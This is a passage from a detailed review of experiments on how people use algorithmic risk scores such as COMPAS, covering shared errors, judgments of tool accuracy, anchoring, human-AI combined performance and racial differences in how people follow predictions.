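Dressel and Farid emphasised that workers with seven facts had matched COMPAS, which had 137. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Holsinger and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, also write that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records contribute to that score. Dressel and Farid's own results suggest that the extra items add little, since a simple formula with just two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS. The workers and COMPAS therefore differed less in useful information than the counts of seven and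 137 suggest.

They also used it in similar ways. When Tan and colleagues trained models to reproduce the workers' pooled answers and the COMPAS scores, the number of earlier offences was the most important fact for both, followed by age. Workers gave more weight than COMPAS to earlier offences and to whether the charge was a felony. Tan and colleagues then counted how often each was right about the same defendant:

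| | Workers right | Workers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS right** | 49.0% | 16.2% |
| **COMPAS wrong** | 15.9% | 18.9% |

COMPAS and the workers were each wrong about 35% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about roughly 12% of defendants, but both were wrong about 18.9%. The workers had independently reached the same wrong answer in more than half of the cases that COMPAS got wrong, so their own judgment would have given them no reason to object.

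The workers disagreed with 46% of COMPAS's wrong predictions and 25% of its right ones, so their disagreement carried some information (a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 0.57). But COMPAS was right almost twice as often as it was wrong, so overruling it whenever the workers disagreed would have corrected 159 of the 1,000 predictions and made 162 right ones wrong. Tan and colleagues tried to do better with statistical models trained to determine when to trust the workers and when to trust COMPAS, but the improvements were mostly within the margin of error.

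The cases that both got right were easy ones. Defendants whom both correctly rated as high risk had 7.9 earlier offences and were 30 years old on average, while those whom both correctly rated as low risk had 0.34 and were 41. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished the cases both got wrong from the rest.

Some of this overlap would remain even if people and the tool both made the best possible predictions from the profile. If 40 of 100 defendants with identical profiles will be arrested again, the best yes-or-no prediction for each defendant is "no". Both people and the tool would then be wrong about the same 40 defendants. A person who sees only the profile cannot correct these mistakes.

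Knowing one more fact about these defendants could improve predictions. Suppose that half of them have a steady job and a 20% risk, and the other half have no job and a 60% risk. Someone who knows who has a job can forecast 20% or 60% instead of 40%, which raises the highest possible average prediction score from 0.76 to 0.80. The person still has to recognise that the fact matters and give it the right weight. In Lin and colleagues' study, workers ranked people little better when they had information about employment, drug use and eight other factors. Tan and colleagues note that, in other research, judges and doctors sometimes made worse decisions because of how they responded to information that only they had.

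## Can people tell how accurate a risk tool is?

People who cannot tell which of a tool's predictions are wrong may still know roughly how often it is wrong and how its accuracy compares with their own. That would be enough to decide how much weight to give the tool in general. Green and Chen tested whether people know this in their 2018 experiment with predictions about defendants, and again in 2019 with predictions about both defendants and loan applicants.

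### How accurate people were with the tool's help

The 2019 experiment was larger than the one in 2018, which had 554 participants. It had 1,156 participants who judged defendants and 732 who judged loans, and each saw 40 cases. Green and Chen randomly assigned them to six conditions:

- *Baseline*: the profile alone.
- *RA Prediction*: the profile and the tool's percentage together.
- *Default*: the same, with the tool's percentage already selected on the answer form.
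- *Update*: one answer from the profile alone, then a second after seeing the tool's percentage.
- *Explanation*: the tool's percentage, with a list of the facts that made it notably higher or lower.
- *Feedback*: the tool's percentage, then the real outcome after each answer.

The table gives average prediction scores for people without the tool, people who saw its percentage in the plainest form, and the tool itself. The last column is the score a person would have earned by answering 30% for every case, calculated from the share of bad outcomes among each experiment's cases.

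| Experiment | People alone | People with the tool | Tool | Answering 30% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, 2018 | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.791 |
| Defendants, 2019 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.781 |
| Loans, 2019 | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.806 |

Seeing the tool's predictions helped people in all three tasks, closing 59%, 46% and 68% of the gap between the unaided score and the tool's. In 2018, people who saw the predictions had a false positive rate of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for people without the tool and 10.1% for the tool itself. Even with this help, they scored slightly lower than someone who gave every case the same answer. Giving the same answer every time cannot separate risky defendants from safe ones, but it avoids the large errors that the scoring formula penalises most. Among the other 2019 conditions, people did somewhat better in Update and worse in Feedback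 than in RA Prediction, while Default and Explanation made no significant difference.

The participants would have earned more by copying the tool. Of those who described their strategy in 2018, the ten who copied it had an average score of 0.81, the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77, and everyone else averaged 0.79. These groups are small, but in 2019 average scores were also higher in conditions where people matched the tool more often, although for loans this pattern was not quite statistically significant. In 2018, people gave the same answer as the tool in only 41% of cases. To realize that they should follow it more often, they would have had to know that it was more accurate than they were.

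### What participants thought of the tool and of themselves

The exit surveys in both experiments used a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). In 2018, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.2 on average, and those who were more confident tended to have done worse. Green and Chen found this pattern with and without the tool, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and other survey answers.

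Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its average score on the 25 cases they had judged. Their ratings of its fairness were also unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for black and white defendants in those cases. But participants could generally tell how much the tool had influenced them, since those who reported more influence tended to give answers closer to the tool's.

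In 2019, Green and Chen repeated the questions about confidence and accuracy. They also tested for calibrated reliance using the method described earlier, in which a positive slope means that the tool had more influence in cases where it scored better. They ran each test separately for each of the five conditions that showed the tool in each of the two tasks, giving ten results per question.

| Relationship tested | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
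|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and the participant's own score | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Rating of the tool's accuracy and the tool's score | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Influence of the tool and the tool's score in that case | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The only positive result in the table, from the Explanation condition for loans, is weak evidence that explanations help people rely on the tool at the right times. Even if there were no real effects, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and this one was 0.006. The same condition gave a negative result for defendants.

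The other negative results for reliance came from RA Prediction and Feedback, also for defendants. Three negative results out of ten is more than chance would usually produce. But as shown earlier, a negative slope can come from the mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, even if people recognise bad forecasts.

### What participants could have known

Green and Chen conclude that participants were unable to evaluate the tool's accuracy or their own. Most of them lacked the information to do so, because only participants in the Feedback condition learned how cases had turned out. Everyone on a given task also saw predictions from the same model, so the tool's measured accuracy differed between participants only because they had seen different cases.

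In 2018, the tool's average score on a participant's 25 cases ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Luck alone could produce most of that range, though it looks wide enough that people should notice it. Suppose every defendant had a true risk of 30% and the tool always predicted 30%. No forecast could be better, yet the tool would score 0.91 for each defendant who kept to the terms of release and 0.51 for each who did not. If 304 participants each saw 25 random cases, the tool's average would typically be about 0.88 for the luckiest participant and 0.69 for the unluckiest.

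The predictions gave participants only a weak clue to the tool's accuracy. A calibrated tool scores 0.91 on average for defendants with a 10% risk and 0.75 for defendants with a 50% risk, so a participant who saw many low percentages could have guessed that the tool would score well. Nothing on the screen showed the rest of the variation in scores.

The fairness test used even less data. About 18 of a participant's 25 defendants kept to the terms of release, and the tool wrongly gave about two of them a risk of 50% or more. The comparison between black and white defendants therefore often depended on one or two defendants, and participants could not know which ones. Green and Chen call it a rough measure.

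Participants had the information to judge the tool's influence, because they saw its percentage next to their own answer 25 times. Their success on that question suggests that the poor results elsewhere did not come from careless answers.

Missing outcomes do not fully explain the result for confidence, because luck would blur any relationship between confidence and skill but would not tend to make confident people do worse. Confident people may trust the tool too little. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the pattern in 2018 also held for people who never saw the tool. Confident people may also choose percentages closer to 0% or 100%, which are penalized heavily when they are wrong. In 2019 the relationship was weaker, and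 eight of the ten tests did not detect it.

The Feedback condition is a fairer test because participants saw the outcome of every case. Even so, the ratings that these 210 people judging defendants and 113 judging loans gave the tool were unrelated to the tool's score. This is the best evidence in the two experiments that people have trouble evaluating a tool even when they have the information. However, to work out the tool's record, a participant would have had to remember 40 percentages and compare each with a yes-or-no outcome. The groups were also small enough that the test could have missed a weak relationship.

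The results suggest only that, after a few dozen cases, people's opinions of a tool had no detectable relation to how well it had just done. Judges often do not learn outcomes either, so a court that surveyed them about a new risk tool after a month could not treat their answers as a check on its accuracy.

No participant saw a bad tool, so the experiments do not show that people would fail to tell a good one from a bad one. In 2019, participants rated the defendant tool's accuracy 3.1 on average and the loan tool's 3.3. These ratings are near the middle of the scale, which seems reasonable for tools of modest accuracy.

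Testing whether people can tell how accurate a risk tool is would require tools of different quality. Automation researchers distinguish *sensitivity*, whether people's estimates rise and fall with a system's reliability, from *calibration*, whether those estimates are close to the true figure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how much experience people have with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. Green and Chen's survey could not measure calibration in this sense because it asked for a rating from 1 to 5 rather than an error rate.

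Even people who see every outcome need many cases to judge how accurate a tool is. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people had up to 100 trials to notice that an aid had become 5% or 10% less reliable. It describes the errors they had to rely on as sparse and partly random. If one aid is right 75% of the time and another 70%, the less accurate one will make fewer errors in about one out of five sets of 100 cases.

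### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who never see outcomes still form opinions of a tool. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether such people judge a tool by how often it agrees with them. Mechanical Turk workers read about real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and answered again.

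Lu and Yin had to vary how often the model agreed with people without changing how often it was right. In a pilot study with 315 workers, they identified cases in which people felt confident and at least 80% gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. They used 20 of these cases in the first part of the experiment and set the model's answers to match the majority's in 40%, 70% or 100% of them. For every correct majority answer the model contradicted, it also contradicted an incorrect one, so all three versions were right in 14 of the 20 cases.

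The 301 participants then judged ten more cases, chosen because people tend to feel unsure about them. Everyone received the same advice on these, and nobody learned any outcomes. Participants whose model had agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate and trusted it more. They were also more likely to switch to its answer in the last ten cases, whether that answer was right or wrong. The difference in switching between the 40% and 100% versions was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

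In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Participants who were told 80% then relied on the model more than those who were told 50%, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect on their reliance. In the 80% group, people the model had agreed with more often still considered it more competent and reliable, although they did not follow it more.

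In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people felt in the cases where the model agreed or disagreed with them. They tried to keep the amount of agreement constant but did not fully succeed, so they limited the analysis to 308 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. People who had mostly agreed with the model in cases where they felt sure relied on it less if it also contradicted them in such cases. If the agreement came in cases where they felt unsure, being contradicted when they felt sure did not change how much they relied on the model. Lu and Yin warn that people who doubt their own expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

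Judging a model by agreement works well for people who are usually right. If a person is right in a share *b* of cases, a model is right in a share *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in a share

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

of cases. Someone who is right 95% of the time would agree with a perfect model in 95% of cases and with a coin toss in 50%, so agreement says a lot about the model. Laypeople in the Broward County experiments were right about 62% of the time. They would agree with a perfect model in 62% of cases and with a coin toss in 50%. Over 25 cases, that is an expected difference of three agreements, which luck can easily hide.

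Tan and colleagues found that laypeople and COMPAS often make the same mistakes, which makes agreement with the tool an even weaker sign that it is accurate. People who judged COMPAS by how often it agreed with them would have given it credit for repeating their own errors.

If participants judged the tool by how closely it agreed with them, that might also explain an odd result from 2019. In the Update condition, participants rated the tool as less accurate when it had done better, for both defendants and loans. They had just given their own answer, so any disagreement was hard to overlook. A calibrated tool scores best on low-risk cases, and laypeople seem to disagree with it most when it predicts a low risk. In 2018, the tool's prediction was 25 points below the average unaided estimate in cases where it was lower, and only 11 points above in cases where it was higher. Participants could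 therefore have marked the tool down for the cases in which it did best. Green and Chen did not test this explanation.

### What people expect beforehand

People also have expectations about algorithms before they use one. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, measured these in a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked about the credit scores of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, and then asked a random half of respondents about COMPAS. Respondents estimated the number of errors per 100 people. For COMPAS, they estimated how many of 100 offenders who were not at risk of reoffending the program would wrongly classify as at risk, and how many of 100 who were at risk it would miss.

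Rebitschek and colleagues converted each pair of answers to an approximate AUC by averaging the two shares that the respondent expected the program to get right. For example, expecting 25 errors in each group of 100 implies an AUC of 0.75. The researchers counted an estimate as roughly correct if it was within about 0.05 of the actual figure.

| | Actual AUC | Average implied by answers | Overestimated accuracy | Underestimated accuracy |
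|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.75 | 61.0% | 24.9% |
| SCHUFA credit score | 0.81 | 0.80 | 45.5% | 33.0% |

Most people thus overestimated the recidivism tool's accuracy. The average estimate for credit scoring was almost exactly right, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. About one respondent in five was close to the actual figure. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people may have a single general expectation of algorithms, which is closer to the actual accuracy of credit scoring than to that of recidivism prediction. Across all the topics in the survey, respondents expected about one decision in four to be wrong.

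The comparison probably understates how far people overestimated COMPAS. The AUC covers every possible cutoff and is usually higher than the average calculated from the error rates at one cutoff. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 32% of the people who were not rearrested and missed more than a third of those who were. These rates give about 0.65, not 0.68, by the method Rebitschek and colleagues applied to their respondents' answers. The SCHUFA figure is less certain because the company reported it about its own product.

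People with a college education were more likely to overestimate the accuracy of both tools, while people with less schooling, lower incomes or recent unemployment were more likely to underestimate it. Educated overseers therefore won't necessarily have realistic expectations of a tool's accuracy.

Respondents expected about 20 to 30 errors per 100 predictions but said they would tolerate only five to seven, far fewer than any recidivism tool described here makes. Their standards for algorithms and human experts did not differ consistently. For recidivism, they expected about as many errors from an expert as from the program.

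These figures come from short interviews, and most respondents were describing tools they had never used. The recidivism questions also referred to offenders "at risk" of reoffending rather than those who go on to reoffend, and Rebitschek and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have affected the answers.

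## What do people do when a particular prediction is wrong?

People who misjudge a tool's overall accuracy could still oversee it usefully if they objected to its wrong predictions. Two studies tested this in 2019 using defendants from Broward County, and their results appear to conflict. In one, altered risk scores strongly shifted people's own ratings up or down. In the other, people rarely changed their answers after receiving a tool's advice.

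### Altering the scores

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) started with genuine COMPAS scores. They recruited 225 workers on Mechanical Turk and divided them into three equal groups, which all judged the same 40 defendants. The first group saw only a short profile, which included the defendant's race. The second also saw the COMPAS score. The third saw both, plus a disclaimer, based on wording from the *Loomis* judgment, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Workers gave each defendant their own risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They earned $1, plus $2 if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

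The group without scores was right 54.2% of the time, the group with scores 51.0%, and the group with scores and the disclaimer 53.5%. Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a significant difference, although COMPAS is right about 65% of the time. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about four points around the three-point drop in the group with scores only, so the score is unlikely to have raised accuracy on these 40 defendants by more than about one point.

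Workers may have ignored the scores, or they may have followed good and bad scores alike, so that gains and losses cancelled out. To find out whether scores influenced people at all, Vaccaro and Waldo ran a second experiment with the same 40 defendants and altered every score:

low score = max(0, COMPAS − 3)

high score = min(10, COMPAS + 3)

A defendant with a COMPAS score of 5 was shown with a score of 2 in the low-score group and 8 in the high-score group. Workers in the low-score group rated defendants 3.88 on average, and those in the high-score group rated the same defendants 5.96.

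This test of error detection does not depend on luck, as a comparison with outcomes does. Whatever a defendant's real risk is, at least one of the two scores, 2 or 8, must be off by three or more points. People who could recognise a bad score from the profile would have given the defendant about the same rating in either group.

Vaccaro and Waldo measured the pull of the scores with an *anchoring index*:

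anchoring index = (average rating with high score − average rating with low score) / (high score − low score)

The index is 0% if people ignore the number they see and 100% if their ratings move as far as the number does. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a rigged wheel before guessing what percentage of African nations were in the United Nations. Those whose wheel stopped at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those whose wheel stopped at 65 guessed 45%. The guesses differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the index was 36%.

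Vaccaro and Waldo report an average index of about 57% for the risk scores. That looks high, given that average ratings differed by 2.08 points. The scores were six points apart for defendants in the middle of the scale and three to five points apart near the ends, where there was no room to add or subtract a full three points. A difference of 2.08 is 35% of six points and 52% of four, so the scores probably influenced ratings somewhat less than 57% suggests, though still substantially.

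Anchoring is usually considered a bias because the number is irrelevant, like the position of the wheel. But a risk score is supposed to be informative, and nobody told the workers that theirs were false, so it was reasonable for them to give the scores some weight. Workers may also have used the scores to learn what a "4" or a "6" meant on an unfamiliar scale. If so, some of the gap between the groups comes from using the scale differently rather than from viewing the defendants differently. Still, there were signs that the scores were wrong. In the low-score group, for example, no defendant had a score above 7, however long his record.

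### Advice after a first answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), participants answered before they saw any advice. The first of the three studies used 50 of the 1,000 defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment and had 103 participants, recruited through Prolific, another online platform. COMPAS's method of calculation is not public, so the researchers trained their own simple model on the ProPublica data. The model was right in 68% of cases.

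Participants read a profile, predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the tool's prediction ("will" or "will not") and a reminder that the tool was right for 68% of defendants. They answered again with their first answer still visible. Everyone earned a flat £2. Two follow-up studies added feedback and financial incentives.

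Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, 340 of them towards the tool's advice and 50 away from it. They already agreed with the tool 72% of the time, but when they disagreed, they switched in only 23% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Adopting the tool's answer every time would have raised it to 68%.

The published counts and accuracy rates are enough to work out roughly how often participants disagreed with the tool when it was right and when it was wrong:

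| | Tool right (3,502 answers) | Tool wrong (1,648 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed before seeing the advice | 930 (27%) | 530 (32%) |
| Disagreed after seeing the advice | 750 (21%) | 420 (25%) |

Participants were slightly more likely to disagree with the tool when it was wrong. The advice then led them to drop about a fifth of their objections, at similar rates whether or not the objection was justified. In about 1,120 other cases, participants had made the same mistake as the tool before they saw its prediction, so the advice could only reassure them. Participants' final confidence averaged about one point higher on the seven-point scale when the tool agreed with their first answer than when it did not.

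Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants could partly infer how good the advice was. They rated the difficulty of each case from 0 to 4, with cases rated harder the closer the defendant's COMPAS score was to the middle of the scale. In their statistical model, each one-point increase in difficulty raised the share of final answers that contradicted the tool by about seven percentage points when the tool predicted no new crime, and by about five when it predicted one.

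In the model, participants' answers were also related to what the defendants later did, but the pattern was inconsistent. In the easiest cases where the tool predicted a new crime, 98% of participants agreed with it when the defendant did reoffend and 86% when he did not, as one would expect if people could sense an error. But when the tool predicted no new crime, participants contradicted it less often when it was wrong (12%) than when it was right (18%).

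These links with the outcome are no longer significant once the model allows for differences between individual cases. The study has thousands of answers but only 50 defendants. The tool was wrong about 16 of them, and only four of those errors were wrong predictions of a new crime. If one of those four defendants had an unusual profile that led many people to answer "no", participants would appear to be good at spotting errors. The link with difficulty remains significant in this model, but it is weak evidence that people evaluated the advice. More than nine in ten final answers were the same as the first ones, and people tend to disagree about borderline defendants even without a tool, so some of them will contradict whatever the tool predicts.

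Participants changed 8.5% of their answers after a prediction of no new crime and 5.7% after a prediction of a new crime. The researchers also report that advice had a stronger effect when it favoured the defendant, but participants disagreed with the tool far more often when it predicted no new crime, so they had more answers to change. Judged by the percentage fall in disagreements, the less favourable advice was more persuasive. Disagreements with a prediction of a new crime fell by 26%, from 309 to 229, while disagreements with a prediction of no new crime fell by 18%, from 1,149 to 939. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar but much larger difference.

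### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that participants in the second study had committed to an answer before they saw the score, while Vaccaro and Waldo's workers could see it from the start. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that this difference in timing may have been critical, and they tested how timing affects judgments of guilt.

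In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment (high, medium or low) before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other half saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it first, then gave their own judgment.

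In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. Seeing the AI's rating first was an advantage when the AI was right. Among those who did, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

So far this supports the timing explanation. But when the people who had judged first then saw the false rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%, so committing to an answer had not protected them. In the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, answering first also didn't keep people's answers further from the tool's predictions.

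The type of answer people gave probably explains more of the difference. Vaccaro and Waldo found their large effect in ratings on a scale, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found their small one in yes-or-no answers. Fogliato and colleagues collected both types of answer from the same people and found the same difference. Yes-or-no answers can miss a change in someone's estimate, because a person whose estimate falls from 80% to 60% after seeing a low score still answers "yes".

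In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, a false AI rating more often moved people's judgments toward the middle of the scale than reversed them. In the first, 150 participants had to confirm or modify the false rating. Only 25 adopted it, while 67 chose "medium" and 58 gave the right answer. In the second, 260 participants rated defendants' guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. For apparently innocent defendants, the average was 18 among participants who had not yet seen the false rating and 28 among those who had, which is still well on the side of innocence.

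The studies also differed in what they told participants about the tool's accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues said it was wrong about a third of the time, which may have made participants more willing to keep their own answers. Vaccaro and Waldo gave no accuracy figure.

People who rarely change their answers reject a lot of bad advice, but they also reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* pools ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to rearrest prediction. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's, they kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. People therefore had some ability to tell wrong advice from right (a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 0.4), but most of their resistance to wrong advice came from a general reluctance to switch.

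### Can a person with a tool beat the tool alone?

If people correct a tool's mistakes and leave its good predictions alone, they should be more accurate with the tool than the tool is by itself. Being more accurate with the tool than without it doesn't show that people correct its mistakes, because they could achieve that by blindly copying a tool that is more accurate than they are.

For yes-or-no predictions, it is easy to calculate how selective people have to be. Suppose the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person overrides a share *r* of its right predictions and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Together they are right in a share

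*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

of cases. This is higher than *a* only if

*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To be more accurate than a tool that is right 68% of the time, people must override its wrong predictions at more than 2.1 times the rate at which they override its right ones. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants' final answers contradicted 25% of the wrong predictions and 21% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.2. The pooled workers whom Tan and colleagues compared with COMPAS came much closer, with a ratio of 1.8 against a required 1.9. The required ratio rises quickly as tools improve, reaching 9 for a tool that is right 90% of the time.

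None of the three experiments on rearrest or reoffending that collected yes-or-no answers passed the test:

| Experiment | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and Waldo | 54.2% | 51.0% | 65% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66% |

Participants in Green and Chen's experiments gave percentages, and they also scored lower with the tool's help than the tool did alone. Beating the tool is easier with percentages, because people can do it without detecting any errors. If a defendant's true risk is 40%, the tool predicts 50% and the person's own estimate is 30%, moving halfway to the tool's prediction gives the right answer. Someone who moved halfway every time, without judging individual predictions, could beat the tool if their own estimates and the tool's predictions tended to err in opposite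 directions. The participants' lower scores therefore suggest that their own estimates added too little information to make up for the errors they introduced.

### The same test in other fields

The pattern also appears outside criminal justice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone and how well the two performed together. The tasks included medical diagnosis, spotting fake reviews and writing text. To compare such different tasks, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

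People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the people or the AI, with an average *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second average was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as they do when predicting rearrest. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

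Combining people and AI gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better than people at the task (*g* = −0.54), but better results than either alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. To beat the AI in either task, people had to override its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate of its right ones, and only those judging birds knew enough to do it. Predicting rearrest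 is closer to the hotel review task, since the tool usually outperforms laypeople.

An update found a similar result with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it adds no direct evidence about the kind of risk tools used in court.

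Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants saw the right answer after each case in only ten of the 74. Combined performance was somewhat better in those ten, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The losses may therefore partly reflect how briefly people had used the systems.

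## Do people follow the tool differently depending on the race of the person judged?

A tool can make people's predictions more accurate on average and still change those predictions differently for black and white defendants. Green and Chen use the term *disparate interactions* when people's use of a tool's predictions raises their risk estimates more, or lowers them less, for one racial group. This can happen even if the tool treats the groups alike, so an audit of the tool alone would not reveal it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who study public-sector decisions, use a related term, *selective adherence* to algorithmic advice.

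### Two ways to measure it

Green and Chen tested for disparate interactions in both their 2018 and 2019 experiments with defendants. One of their measures compares the tool's influence, which is the share of the gap between the unaided estimate and the tool's prediction that people close:

influence gap = average influence for black defendants − average influence for white defendants

They calculate it separately for cases where the tool predicts a higher risk than people do on their own and cases where it predicts a lower one. Following the tool closely counts against a defendant in the first group and in his favour in the second, so a single average could hide unequal treatment.

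The other measure starts from the tool's prediction and looks at how far people depart from it:

deviation = participant's answer − tool's prediction

deviation gap = average deviation for black defendants − average deviation for white defendants

This measure needs no control group, but it cannot show whether the tool changed anyone's estimate. Suppose people's unaided estimates exceed the tool's predictions by more for black defendants than for white defendants, and people who see the predictions move their estimates halfway toward them for both groups. The deviation gap will be positive, even though people followed the tool equally for both groups.

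### The 2018 results

The 2018 experiment used 303 black and 197 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the tool predicted a higher risk than people did | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence when the tool predicted a lower risk | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Average deviation from the tool | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |
| Answers above the tool's prediction | 30.0% | 22.0% |
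| Answers equal to it | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Answers below it | 29.2% | 37.2% |

When the tool's prediction was higher, it had about a quarter more influence on estimates for black defendants than for white defendants (p = 0.02), but race made no difference when the prediction was lower. Participants matched the tool equally often for both groups. When their estimates differed from the tool's, they were higher about as often as lower for black defendants, but mostly lower for white defendants.

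The tool still improved predictions for both groups by about the same proportion. It closed 58.7% of the gap between people's unaided prediction score and the tool's own score for black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. Even with the tool, participants had a higher false positive rate for black defendants (18.3%) than for white defendants (9.0%).

### How solid is the influence gap?

The difference between 0.68 and 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be trivial or large. Green and Chen also grouped defendants by how far the tool's prediction was from the control group's average. The racial difference was significant only where the prediction was about ten points above that average. In these cases, influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.52 for white defendants.

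This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the tool's predictions were seldom much higher than the control group's estimates. When they were higher, the gap averaged 11 points, and dividing by a gap that small makes small changes in people's estimates look large. Where the tool was about ten points higher, it raised estimates by 6.4 points for black defendants and 5.1 points for white defendants, a difference of 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

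Small gaps also make the measure sensitive to noise in the control group, where only about a dozen people judged each defendant. Suppose the tool predicts 30%, people who see it average 26%, and a very large control group would average 20%. The influence is then 0.6. But if the actual dozen average 23%, the measured influence is 0.43, and if they average 17%, it is 0.69.

Simply comparing how far estimates moved avoids the division. Across all defendants for whom the tool predicted a higher risk, it raised estimates by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.076). Green and Chen got a stronger result (p = 0.003) when they analysed individual answers instead of averages for each defendant. But that test treats answers from the same participant, or about the same defendant, as independent, which makes the result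 look more certain than it is.

### Five more comparisons in 2019

In 2019, Green and Chen repeated both tests with 965 people who saw the tool in one of five ways. When the tool's prediction was higher, it had more influence for black defendants in all five conditions, though the difference was significant in only three.

| Condition | Influence gap when the tool was higher | Deviation gap |
|---|---|---|
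| RA Prediction (profile and prediction together) | 0.38 (p = 0.001) | 2.3 points |
| Feedback (outcome shown after each answer) | 0.38 (p = 0.02) | 4.1 points |
| Update (own answer first) | 0.07 (p < 0.0001) | 0.6 points (p = 0.053) |
| Default and Explanation | Positive, not significant | Between 0.6 and 4.1 points, significant |

In RA Prediction, when the tool's prediction was higher, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. People gave these predictions as much weight as their own judgment when the defendant was black, but little weight when the defendant was white. When the tool's prediction was lower, it had slightly more influence for white defendants in every condition, but the difference was significant only in Update, where the gap was 0.05.

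New participants in the 2019 experiment showed a gap in the same direction, so the first result is less likely to be due to chance. But the five conditions are not independent of one another, because they all used the same 300 defendants, and four of them took their unaided estimates from the same 191 people in the Baseline group. If those people happened to misjudge certain white defendants, the error would appear in all four conditions.

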